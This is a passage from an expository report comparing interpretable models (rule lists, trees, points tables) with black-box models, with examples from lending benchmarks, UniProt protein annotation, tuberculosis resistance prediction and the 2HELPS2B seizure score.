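Accuracy counts every error equally, but the people who bear the errors seldom do. Suppose the 1,000 cases are loan applications, a default costs the lender $10,000, and refusing a good borrower costs $1,000 in lost profit. Errors that both models make cancel out, so only the 60 disagreements matter. They might divide like this:

| | Defaulters accepted | Good borrowers refused | Cost |
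|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only the rules make (35) | 10 | 25 | $125,000 |
| Errors only the black box makes (25) | 12 | 13 | $133,000 |

The rules are one point less accurate and $8,000 cheaper. But if one of the 25 borrowers they wrongly refused had instead been a defaulter they accepted, the rules would be the more expensive option by $1,000. The cost difference therefore needs a confidence interval too, usually a relatively wider one, because a few expensive errors make up most of the cost. The simplest way to get one is to redraw the test cases at random many times and recalculate the difference each time.

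Each model should also use the cut-off that suits these costs. Refusing an applicant saves money on average once the risk of default exceeds 1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000), or about 9 percent. For a points table or a black box, this only requires moving the threshold. A list of yes-or-no rules has to be learned again, with each missed default counted as ten errors, before the comparison is fair. In medicine there may be no agreed way to weigh a missed illness against a needless treatment, and reporting the two counts separately is then better.

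### Why the gap can vanish

Outcomes are noisy when the inputs don't fully determine them. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may lose her job and default while the other repays. Noise reduces how much accuracy a model can gain from fine distinctions and makes those distinctions harder to learn.

Suppose a subtle combination of inputs identifies 2 percent of applicants, whose true risk of default is 55 percent. A simple model that misses the combination predicts that they will repay and is correct for 45 percent of them. A complex model that finds it predicts that they will default and is correct for 55 percent, which raises overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If everyone in the group were certain to default, finding the combination would raise accuracy by 2 points. In a training set of 1,000 records, the group would have 20 members, of whom about 11 would default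 and 9 would repay. No algorithm could reliably distinguish that from an even split.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and their co-authors have turned this intuition into a general argument. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose error is within a small margin of the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that when this set is large, it is likely to contain simple models. Rudin's essay *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why by treating each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assuming that every complex model has a simple one within a small distance δ. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls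 of radius δ, each ball must contain a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best.

Noise is what makes the set large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and two colleagues describe how this happens:

1. Noise makes the recorded outcomes vary more.
2. Models therefore do worse on new cases than on the training data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models.
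4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all the possible models comes close to the best one.

They demonstrated the fourth step on 19 datasets. They also proved that, for one kind of linear model, adding noise to the inputs increases the share of good models.

The argument requires enough noise and a simple class of models that can approximate the complex one, and either can be missing. Rudin herself says the effect may be weaker where there is little noise, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that it is easy to construct cases with a tiny Rashomon set.

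Parity is hard for trees and additive models even when the data has little noise. The table has eight yes-or-no columns, and the answer is yes when an odd number of them are yes. In *Seldon TFM family*, the Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026) flipped 5 percent of the answers and gave the task to ten neural networks built for tables. Three reached 95.4 percent accuracy, the best possible, while six got no higher than 67.4 percent. Any seven columns give no information about the answer without the eighth, so a tree must check all eight before any of its answers beats a guess, and it needs 256 leaves to reach the best accuracy. An additive model can't solve the task at all. But a readable model still exists, because "count the yeses and check whether the total is odd" is a short formula that solves it.

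**Many weak signals.** Suppose 25 yes-or-no inputs each match the outcome 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the two outcomes are equally common. A scorecard that gives each input one point and predicts the outcome with more points is right 85 percent of the time. A tree with six levels uses only six inputs in any one case, so it can be right at most 68 percent of the time. To match the scorecard, a tree would need more than ten million leaves. Requiring rules in the strict sense would lower accuracy by 17 percentage points here, but a requirement that allowed scorecards would not lower it.

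**Raw data.** No short rule about the brightness of single pixels comes close to recognising a tumour, because simple functions of pixels imitate a neural network poorly. Text has the same problem. The BeyondArena benchmark uses a large language model to turn each text column into 32 numbers, and a rule such as "accept if the seventeenth number is above 0.3" would be short but meaningless.

### What the benchmarks compared

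The two largest recent studies of readable models leave open how much accuracy rules give up, though they are often taken as evidence about rules. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compares seven additive models with seven common ones on 20 datasets. Billa and colleagues call the result strong evidence against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability. They also note that the study concentrates on additive models and leaves out other readable ones, and that decision trees scored low on interpretability under its criteria.

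Billa and colleagues' own study is much larger. They ran nine methods on 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They used four of the methods on both kinds of dataset, so there were twelve in total. None of the twelve is a black box, so the study can rank readable models against each other but can't measure the performance gap between them and black boxes. It doesn't include any rule lists either.

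It does show that, for numerical outcomes, the good results of additive models carry over to formulas but not to trees. EBM came first, with symbolic regression close behind, and a test of their raw scores found no significant difference between the two. Trees were in the bottom group with plain linear models, and they fell further behind when the test cases came from a range of outcomes missing from the training data. Formulas did best on small datasets and worse on large ones. The likely cause is a length penalty that was too strict for large samples, since tripling the computing time didn't help and the formulas stayed short however much data there was.

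For yes-or-no outcomes, most methods had overlapping results, including greedy trees and GOSDT. EBM had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size, its balance and the overlap between the two outcomes. This failed almost completely for yes-or-no outcomes, so choosing a method still requires trying several on the data at hand.

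The gap itself appears in a comparison by Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*. They set a single carefully optimised tree against XGBoost, a standard black box that adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On 17 datasets the gap ran from 0.3 points in favour of the tree to 6.6 points against it, with a median of 1.5. Six of the datasets show the range:

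| Dataset | Single tree (% right) | XGBoost (% right) | Gap in points | Extra errors by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 70.52 | 71.16 | 0.64 | 2% |
| Adult (income) | 85.98 | 87.01 | 1.03 | 8% |
| Phishing websites | 95.28 | 97.33 | 2.05 | 77% |
| California housing | 88.93 | 91.01 | 2.08 | 23% |
| Wine | 83.40 | 88.64 | 5.24 | 46% |
| Rl (from a machine learning contest) | 76.14 | 82.78 | 6.64 | 39% |

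The first and third rows fit the argument about noise. Nobody predicts loan defaults well, and the tree loses almost no accuracy on them. Phishing sites are easy to recognise, and the tree makes nearly twice as many mistakes on them, although the gap is only two points. Rl fits less well, since even XGBoost gets 17 percent of its cases wrong, yet the gap is the widest of all. A high error rate may come from noise or from a pattern that is hard to find, and only a good black box can help tell which.

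These figures are also relevant to rule lists, because a list with one rule per leaf can reproduce any tree. The best list of that length therefore fits the training data at least as well as the tree does.

### The strongest current black boxes

Tabular foundation models have replaced XGBoost as the strongest models on small and medium tables. They are neural networks that are trained once, usually on artificial tables, and then work on new tables without further training. The user supplies labelled and unlabelled rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass. *TabFM* (2026) presents Google's model of this type, and others include TabPFN-3.5, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular.

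TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues started in 2025, publicly ranks models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. A model that leads another by 400 points should beat it ten times for every loss. *Seldon TFM family* reports that the ranking had 109 entries on 16 November 2026, with LimiX-2 at about 1,998 points, Kumo-Tabular at about 1,971 and Neuralk-AI's own Seldon at 1,904. The top twelve all ran without tuning.

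A lead of nearly 1,000 Elo points can't be converted into points of accuracy, because Elo depends only on which model wins each comparison. A model that was better by a thousandth on every dataset would get the same rating as one that was better by a tenth.

How far a single tree or rule list trails the best models is uncertain, because the main benchmarks don't compare them directly. Neither the 16 models that launched TabArena, which include EBM and a linear model, nor BeyondArena's 11 models include a single tree or rule list, and the strongest models in Heile and colleagues' main comparison are XGBoost and random forests. BeyondArena's ranking for randomly split data allows an indirect comparison. It rates XGBoost with default settings at 1,000 and Kumo-Tabular at 1,576, a gap at which Kumo-Tabular should win about 96 percent of comparisons. A single tree is typically one or two points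 behind XGBoost, which is itself nearly always behind the best foundation model by an unknown amount, so the 1.5-point median is best read as a minimum on data of this kind. In noisy domains the additional loss is probably small, because a better model can't predict what the inputs don't determine, but someone should measure it.

*Beyond IID* tested three foundation models against eight conventional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets and level with the best on another fifth. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on tests with groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals. Newer versions have come out since, but a fair comparison on a large table should still include tuned boosted trees. Several people who run these benchmarks also develop foundation models, which they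 disclose in their papers. The benchmarks' code and most of their data are public, so a sceptical lender or regulator can add a rule list and rerun the comparison.

### Trees that pass on the hard cases

Where the gap is too wide to accept, Heile and colleagues offer a middle course. Each leaf of their tree either gives an answer or defers, which means that it passes the case on. A second small tree takes the deferred cases and may defer some of them again, and whatever remains at the end goes to a black box. The algorithm minimises

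errors + η × number of cases deferred + τ × number of splits,

where η (eta) is the price of a deferral and τ (tau) the price of a longer tree, both measured in errors. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf, the leaf's best answer would be wrong for 12 of them, the black box would be wrong for 4, and η is 0.05. Deferring costs 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. If its best answer had been wrong for only 8, it would have kept the cases.

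This method can go wrong when the black box has memorised its training data. The black box then looks most accurate where it has memorised most, so the tree defers cases to it that it will get wrong. Heile and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining the black box after each stage, with full weight on the deferred cases and less weight on other cases the further they are from the deferred ones.

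When it deferred at most a quarter of cases, the combination nearly matched XGBoost on California housing (90.99 against 91.01 percent) and phishing (97.28 against 97.33). On Rl it closed just over half the gap. Deferring about 40 percent of cases was enough to bring it within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. Earlier methods of this kind had to defer most cases to get that close.

The result is fully symbolic only if the last stage is readable too, and Heile and colleagues allow for this by letting another tree replace the black box. With a black box at the end, a lender that deferred a quarter of 100,000 applications would make 25,000 decisions that nobody could trace. These applicants could learn which conditions sent them to the black box, but those it refused could not learn why. They would also tend to be the applicants for whom simple rules work worst, and who may have the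 most reason to contest the outcome.

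## Biology: annotating proteins and predicting drug resistance

UniProt, a public database of protein sequences, uses learned rules to label tens of millions of its entries. Institutes in Britain, Switzerland and the United States run it jointly, and biologists use it to find out what a protein does and where in the cell it works. An organism's genome shows which proteins it can make but not what they do, and experiments are too slow to study them all. Curators summarise the existing experiments in a reviewed section called Swiss-Prot. According to UniProt's release notes (2026), Swiss-Prot had 574,627 entries in January 2026, while the unreviewed section, TrEMBL, had 202,556,314. Most of the unreviewed proteins will never be studied experimentally, so any description of them has to come from a program.

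### From decision trees to ARBA

The method goes back to 2001, when Kretschmann and two colleagues trained C4.5, a greedy decision-tree learner, on Swiss-Prot to predict keywords. UniProt later used the same algorithm in a system called SAAS. *Prediction of Metabolic Pathway Involvement in Prokaryotic UniProtKB Data* (Boudellioua, Saidi and colleagues, 2016) explains that SAAS kept a rule only if it was right for more than 95 percent of the reviewed entries it applied to.

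UniProt replaced SAAS with the Association-Rule-Based Annotator (ARBA) in release 2020_04, in August 2020. UniProt (2020) announced about 23,000 rules that annotated more than 85 million proteins, 35 million of which had no annotation before. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2020) report in *UniProt* that the share of unreviewed entries covered by learned or hand-written rules rose from 35 to 49 percent.

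Boudellioua and colleagues describe an early version of the method. It predicts which metabolic pathway, or chain of chemical reactions, a protein from a bacterium or an archaeon (another kind of single-celled organism) takes part in. One of its rules reads:

IF the sequence matches signatures IPR004804 and IPR002616, AND the organism belongs to the Archaea, THEN label the protein "archaeosine-tRNA biosynthesis".

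A signature is a pattern that marks a protein as a member of a known family or as containing a known part. The signatures come from InterPro, a database that combines the work of several groups. The label means that the protein helps to make a modified component of transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. The program found this rule in four steps:

1. It treated each of 96,280 reviewed entries as a shopping basket containing the protein's signatures, the groups its organism belongs to and its known pathways.
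2. An algorithm called Apriori looked for combinations that occurred in at least 20 baskets. It starts with single items and extends only the common ones, since adding an item can never make a combination more frequent. It kept a rule only if every entry that met the conditions also had the label. This produced 568,006 rules.
3. A filter scored the rules on four measures and picked the best. It then discarded every rule that had the same conclusion and shared a condition with the chosen one, and repeated this until 1,347 rules remained.
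4. The program joined rules with the same conclusion by "or", which gave 352 models.

The whole run took 77 minutes on a desktop computer. Two of the measures in step 3 are

confidence = entries with the conditions and the label / entries with the conditions,

lift = confidence / share of all entries with the label.

The archaeosine rule has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 2,983, which means that one entry in 2,983 has this label, or about 32 in all. The rule also applies to about 32 entries, so it finds every known case with no false positives.

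ARBA uses the same two kinds of condition, but it also predicts names, chemical activities, locations in the cell and other properties. It leaves out data that can't safely be transferred from one protein to another, such as specific biophysical measurements. According to UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by ARBA machine learning models* (2021), when the training data includes a term from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of protein functions, ARBA adds the more general terms it implies. A protein with the label "protein kinase activity" would also get "kinase activity", so ARBA can learn a rule for the general function even where examples of the specific one are scarce.

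UniProt recalculates the rules for every release and links each prediction to the rule that produced it. A biologist who doubts a label can open the rule and check its conditions. It also helps to record the release number, because the rule may change in the next release.

### How often the rules are wrong

Boudellioua and colleagues tested their rules by cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set. The rules assigned 109,136 correct labels and 22 wrong ones, and missed 3,824. More than 99.9 percent of the assigned labels were correct (precision), and the rules found 96.6 percent of the true labels (recall).

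The error rate on unreviewed proteins is probably higher. Before the test, Boudellioua and colleagues removed every entry without a known pathway, about 70 percent of Swiss-Prot's entries for these organisms. This was reasonable, because a missing label may only mean that nobody has looked, but the test then couldn't detect a rule that assigned a pathway to a protein that has none.

The random split made the test easier too. Swiss-Prot contains many near-copies of the same protein, so a test protein often had close relatives in the training data. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), for example, lists more than fifteen strains of the bacterium *E. coli* with over 700 entries each. Some of the labels had also come from UniProt's own automatic systems before a curator confirmed them. A learned rule could score well on those labels by matching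 the hand-written rule that produced them.

Boudellioua and colleagues then applied the rules to 6.2 million unreviewed proteins and assigned pathways to 663,724. For proteins that other systems had already labelled, 88 percent of the new predictions were identical to the existing labels, 8 percent were more general or more specific, and 4 percent were different. Some of the different predictions may be correct, because a protein can belong to several pathways.

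UniProt's later papers give rule counts and coverage for ARBA but no error rate. ARBA had 27,338 rules by August 2022 (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *UniProt*). These and the curators' rules together annotated 121 million unreviewed entries, or 53.4 percent. New signatures from PANTHER, a database of protein families, immediately produced 9,141 more rules and predictions for over 20 million more proteins (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

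The 53.4 percent figure is out of date because UniProt has been removing many redundant genomes. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted 200.0 million entries on 20 January 2026, of which UniProt planned to keep 141.1 million. UniProt is keeping all reviewed entries, which are used to train the rules.

### The rules that curators write

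ARBA works alongside UniRule, a system of hand-written rules. EMBL-EBI's *Automatic annotation systems in UniProt* (2026) describes them as the two main systems in use. They are easy to confuse because both use readable conditions on signatures and organisms, but only ARBA's rules are learned.

*UniRule* (MacDougall, Volynkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a protein that helps to maintain the Golgi apparatus, the part of a cell that sorts and packages proteins. A curator starts with the signature PF06419, then requires that the organism have cells with a nucleus and that the protein be at most 900 amino acids long. Every protein that meets these conditions gets the location "Golgi apparatus membrane". A further condition separates fungi from the rest, and each group gets its own description of what the protein does. The length limit excludes 4 percent of the proteins the rule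 would otherwise cover, but prevents the rule from contradicting others.

| | ARBA | UniRule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | learned from Swiss-Prot | written by curators |
| Rules in August 2022 | 27,338 | 8,280 |
| Minimum confidence on reviewed entries | 100% in the early pathway version | 95% |
| When the data change | the program learns the rules again | a curator repairs or withdraws the rule |

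UniRule has better evidence of accuracy than ARBA. MacDougall and colleagues collected 3,575 proteins that UniRule had annotated between 2014 and 2019 and a curator had reviewed for the following release. In each year, the curators confirmed nearly all of the rules' annotations. This tests the rules on new cases, but curators mostly review proteins that somebody has studied, and the rules may do worse on obscure ones. UniProt could run the same test on ARBA.

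### The signatures are not symbolic

The input boundary in this system lies between the protein sequence and its signatures. Pfam, one of the databases behind InterPro, represents most families by a hidden Markov model, a statistical model built from known members of the family. For each position, the model stores the probability of each of the 20 amino acids, along with the chances of a gap or an insertion. A program scores a new sequence against these numbers and reports a match if the score is high enough. A family with 300 positions needs about 6,000 probabilities for the amino acids alone, so nobody could work out a match by hand, though anyone can look up a single number.

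An auditor can therefore read the rules to see why a protein with signature IPR004804 got its label, but not why it got the signature. Curators reduce this problem by checking signatures before adding them to InterPro, according to InterPro's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Finding signatures also takes most of the computing time. When MacDougall and colleagues annotated a bacterium's 4,500 proteins, finding signatures took 98 percent of the six-hour run, and applying the rules took six minutes.

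Rules of this kind also can't label proteins that have no signature. In Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's data, 163.4 million of the 200.0 million entries had at least one, which leaves 18 percent without any. Many other proteins have a signature whose function nobody knows.

### A neural network for the unnamed proteins

UniProt uses ProtNLM, a neural network from Google Research, to name many of the proteins that its rules can't. The network treats naming as translation from amino acids to English. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), the Google researcher Andreea Gane explains that the team trained it on pairs of sequences and names from both the reviewed and unreviewed sections of UniProt. Some of those names came from UniProt's rules, so the network was partly trained to reproduce the rules' output. A later version combines several networks,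 some of which also take the organism's name as input. This makes it less likely to give the name "capsid protein", which refers to part of a virus's shell, to a protein that doesn't come from a virus.

By release 2024_04, ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had called "uncharacterized". It does not use readable rules to produce these names. Users can see a confidence score and the network's ten best guesses, and a separate tool searches the entries of related proteins for the same words. Gane warns that a prediction can look plausible and be wrong. The names are also hard to check, because one protein can have several correct names and even an expert may know too little about the protein to judge.

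The arrangement resembles the trees of Heile and colleagues that pass difficult cases to a black box, except that nobody trained UniProt's rules to decide which cases to pass on. This arrangement doesn't measure the performance gap between the rules and the network, because the network mostly names proteins for which the rules gave no answer. Neural networks and other black boxes have not always annotated proteins well. The 2024 paper reports that when UniProt invited outside teams to predict which parts of proteins bind metals, every entry contained many false positives. A later contest on predicting protein functions went better, and UniProt may use some of the winning code.

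### Mutagenesis, Adam and Eve

Inductive logic programming has long been used in biology, but mostly in research. Its best-known test concerned mutagenicity, a chemical's tendency to damage DNA. In 1996 King, Muggleton and two colleagues gave the learning program Progol the atoms and bonds of 230 compounds, along with laboratory results from bacteria. An earlier study had found that ordinary regression worked for 188 of the compounds and failed for the other 42.

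On the 188 compounds, Progol's rules were as accurate as the best regression and neural network models of the time, without the features that chemists had designed for those models. On the 42 compounds, Progol was significantly more accurate than both kinds of model. It found that a double bond linked to a ring of five atoms was a warning sign, which a chemist could look for in a drawing of the molecule. The higher accuracy on the 42 compounds showed an advantage for learning from relations, but in a set that small, each compound changes the accuracy by more than two percentage points.

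The 188 compounds became a standard test for new algorithms. The rules that entered routine use in this field, however, were mainly hand-written. ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities in medicines, asks companies that rely on computer predictions of mutagenicity to use two methods, one based on expert rules and one statistical. The expert-rule method is usually a program that checks compounds for warning signs that toxicologists have compiled.

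*The Automation of Science* (King et al., 2009) describes Adam, a robot scientist that ran its own experiments on yeast. Biologists knew that certain reactions took place in yeast but not which genes were responsible. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism that people had written from the literature. Adam searched other organisms for genes known to do the same job, looked for similar genes in yeast, and predicted how yeast without the suspected gene would grow on different nutrients. It then grew the strains and compared their growth with its predictions. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no earlier support.

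Adam learned single facts, such as "this gene makes this enzyme", to add to rules people had written. Adam's work is good evidence that a machine can use a readable model to plan useful experiments, but not that it can learn such a model from data.

Adam's successor, Eve, screened chemicals as possible drugs for tropical diseases. In 2015 its makers reported that TNP-470, a compound first developed against cancer, blocks an enzyme of a malaria parasite. Eve used a statistical model relating chemicals' structure to their activity to choose which ones to test, so its results aren't evidence for learned rules either. Both robots were research machines, and neither led to routine use of a learned logic program.

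### Predicting antibiotic resistance

A doctor treating tuberculosis needs to know which drugs will work. The traditional test grows the bacteria with each drug and takes weeks. A model that can predict resistance from the bacteria's genome gives an answer faster. The model needs high sensitivity (the share of resistant samples it identifies as resistant) and high specificity (the share of non-resistant samples it identifies as non-resistant).

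Drouin and colleagues learned rules for predicting drug resistance directly from whole genomes, most fully in *Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees* (2019). They split each genome into all its overlapping stretches of 31 DNA letters and recorded whether it contained each stretch, which produced millions of yes-or-no columns. One of their algorithms grows a decision tree. The other, the set covering machine, adds one condition at a time and joins them all by "and" or all by "or". A condition could be that the genome lacks a particular 31-letter stretch of the normal *rpoB*, the gene for the enzyme that the drug rifampicin blocks. Any mutation within that stretch satisfies the condition, so one short rule can cover several mutations.

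With millions of columns and far fewer genomes, some columns will match the outcome by chance. Drouin and colleagues therefore derived an upper limit on a model's error on new genomes. The limit is lower when the model makes few training errors and uses few conditions. They used it to decide how many conditions a model should have. The limit holds only if the new genomes come from the same population as the training genomes.

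The method produced accurate models for 12 species and 56 antibiotics. These models have been published but not deployed. Many of their conditions pointed to known resistance genes, but others may not identify a cause of resistance. Related bacteria inherit thousands of the same DNA differences, so a stretch of DNA can identify a family that happens to be resistant without causing the resistance. Often many stretches occur in exactly the same genomes, and researchers can't tell from the data which of them matters.

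The rules in clinical use come mostly from catalogues of mutations. The World Health Organization (WHO) published its catalogue for tuberculosis in 2021 and a second edition, based on more than 52,000 samples, in 2023. Each line is in effect a rule with one condition: if the sample has this mutation, expect resistance to this drug.

Most of these lines are learned in a simple sense. For each mutation, analysts looked at samples in which it was the only plausible cause of resistance, counted how many were resistant, and applied fixed statistical thresholds. Experts then added their own rules. For example, any mutation that changes the protein within a short critical section of *rpoB* counts as a sign of resistance to rifampicin, even if it is too rare to assess statistically. The catalogue's grades show which evidence supports each line.

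The clearest accuracy figures for this approach come from an international study published in 2018, before the WHO catalogue, by the CRyPTIC consortium and the 100,000 Genomes Project. The study used a list of known mutations to predict resistance to the four main drugs in 10,209 samples.

| Drug | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Rifampicin | 97.5% | 98.8% |
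| Ethambutol | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Pyrazinamide | 91.3% | 96.8% |

The list provided no prediction when a sample had an unfamiliar mutation in a relevant gene. It provided one for about 95 percent of samples for rifampicin and 90 percent for ethambutol. England's public health laboratories already sequence tuberculosis samples routinely, and a prediction that all four drugs will work can replace the slower test.

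Green and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 18 regions of the tuberculosis genome to predict resistance to 13 drugs. Its AUC ranged from 0.826 to 0.995, depending on the drug, and it was more sensitive than earlier methods. These figures can't be compared directly with the list's, because they come from different samples and use a different measure. For rifampicin and isoniazid, the performance gap between the network and the list must be small, because the list identifies about 97 percent of resistant samples for which it makes a prediction.

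There is more room for improvement with newer drugs. The analysis behind the first WHO catalogue found only two resistance mutations for bedaquiline, delamanid, clofazimine and linezolid combined, because few samples were resistant to them. A neural network trained on the same samples would have had the same few resistant cases to learn from. When the catalogue grades a mutation as uncertain, the laboratory can still grow the bacteria with the drug and wait to see whether they are resistant.

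## Medicine and criminal justice: scores added up by hand

The readable models in daily use in hospitals and courts are nearly always points tables. Most come from expert judgement or ordinary regression. The 2HELPS2B seizure score is an exception, because an algorithm chose its items and their points together from the data.

### One patient's seizure risk

Some patients with brain injuries have seizures that cause no visible movement and appear only on an electroencephalogram (EEG). Recording for days is expensive, so neurologists want to know early who needs it. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, give the six items:

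| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second (with one exception) | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of the patterns in the previous row | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may themselves be seizure activity | 2 |

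The total converts into a risk of seizure. The last two rows show how many patients actually had one.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Original 5,427 recordings | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| 2,111 later patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Suppose a woman has bled into her brain and her right arm twitched rhythmically this morning, which counts as a suspected seizure. Her EEG shows repeating discharges on the left side and nothing else on the list. She scores 2 points, for which the table gives a risk of 27 percent. Adding her 2 points to the table's fixed starting value of −3 gives −1, which corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.269.

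A neurologist has to read the EEG recording before anyone can add up the points. The items come from a standard vocabulary, and Struck and colleagues recommend a public training module for readers who don't know it. They describe agreement between readers as high, but when Jing and colleagues (2023) asked experts to sort short EEG segments into six categories, pairs of experts agreed on only about half of the segments. Two hospitals can therefore use the same table and give similar patients different totals.

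Ustun and Rudin ran RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for whole-number points tables, on recordings from 41 hospitals. There were 87 possible inputs, and one patient in eight had a seizure. The doctors limited the table to at most six items and required that known risk factors never lower the predicted risk. The resulting table had an AUC of 0.819, while a regression with fractional weights and 26 inputs reached 0.845.

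The doctors later asked for a quicker version with at most four items and several limits on which patterns it could combine. The resulting table had an AUC of 0.801. RiskSLIM had proved it optimal on the training data, so the doctors could attribute the lower AUC to their own requirements and decide whether to relax them. A fifth item would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but reading the extra pattern took too long to be worth it. Rounding an ordinary regression gave an AUC of at most 0.761, even without the limits on combining patterns. Someone who had tried only that method might have concluded that no good short table existed.

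Struck and colleagues tested the six-item score on new patients at six medical centres. Its AUC was 0.804 and its calibration error was 4.0 percent, within the 5 percent limit they had set. They scored each patient's whole recording, so a pattern could count even if it appeared after the first seizure. A second test, closer to a real forecast, used only the first hour and left out patients who had already had a seizure by then. The calibration error was 4.2 percent. Struck and colleagues recommend stopping after that hour if the total is 0, recording for 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. Under this scheme, about 3 to 4 percent of each group would have a seizure that the recording missed.

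In January 2025 three hospital campuses in Texas added the score and the recommended times to their EEG reports. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that recording time fell by 22.5 percent for patients with totals of 0 to 2. However, its figures for the separate totals work out to 26.6 hours before the change and 22.6 after, a fall of 15 percent. Doctors still recorded patients with a total of 0 for 16.4 hours on average, although the recommended time was one hour. The comparison left out patients who had seizures, but all 18 of those patients after the change had scored above 2 in the first hour, so the score would not have cut their monitoring short. It is harder to know whether the other patients had seizures later, because doctors cannot detect a silent seizure once the recording has stopped.

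### Where clinical scores come from

Doctors devised some of the best-known scores themselves. In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar chose five signs of a newborn's condition and gave each 0 to 2 points. CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk published in 2001, combines two earlier schemes. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one for each of four other risk factors. Researchers tested it on patient records but did not use an algorithm to choose its points.

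Other scores start from a regression. For the Framingham heart disease tables, for example, statisticians fitted a regression to data from a long study of residents of one Massachusetts town, then rounded the regression's weights into points. Such tables are learned models in the broad sense, although their makers would probably call them statistics. Most scores in use were either derived this way or composed by doctors, and optimised tables such as 2HELPS2B are rare.

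### Regression and machine learning on patient records

The best-known comparison of logistic regression and machine learning is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which covered 71 studies and 282 comparisons. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, which had a higher risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

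Later reviews of single diseases mostly agree:

| Prediction | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recovery after doctors remove a clot in a stroke | AUC 0.83 (0.78 to 0.87) | AUC 0.81 (0.65 to 0.98) |
| Major heart problems after a heart attack, on validation data | C-index 0.80 | C-index 0.76 |

The C-index is a version of the AUC that also accounts for when events happen. The first row comes from *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* and the second from *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*. Both average over studies of different patients, so neither measures the performance gap on the same data. The range for machine learning in strokes is probably wide because the samples were small. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning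 in oncology* reports negligible gains for machine learning in predicting breast cancer survival. It also finds that many of the cancer models it reviewed were poorly built, so a well-tuned model might do better.

These reviews also compare machine learning with full regressions, which may have dozens of fractional weights. Using a table that a nurse can add up loses some further accuracy. For seizures, it fell from 0.845 to 0.819.

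Black boxes do clearly better when they can use data that a points table can't take in. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* calls their superiority clear for medical images and text and inconsistent for tables. Three studies give an idea of the size:

- **Waveforms.** Ouyang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on electrocardiograms taken before surgery to predict death afterwards. Its AUC was 0.83, against 0.67 for the Revised Cardiac Risk Index, a score with six one-point items.
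- **Images.** Yala and colleagues (2019) predicted breast cancer within five years. A network that used mammograms and the usual risk factors had an AUC of 0.70, against 0.67 for regression on the risk factors and 0.62 for an established risk formula.
- **Full records.** Rajkomar and colleagues (2018) gave neural networks everything in the electronic records of two hospital systems. For deaths in hospital the AUC was 0.95 and 0.93, against about 0.85 for an early-warning score based on a few measurements. But a regression on the full records came within about 0.02 of the networks, so most of the gain came from the additional data.

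### COMPAS and its short rivals

The evidence from criminal justice is mainly about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, and uses records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The task is to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. About 45 percent of the defendants were, so predicting that no one will be rearrested is right about 55 percent of the time.

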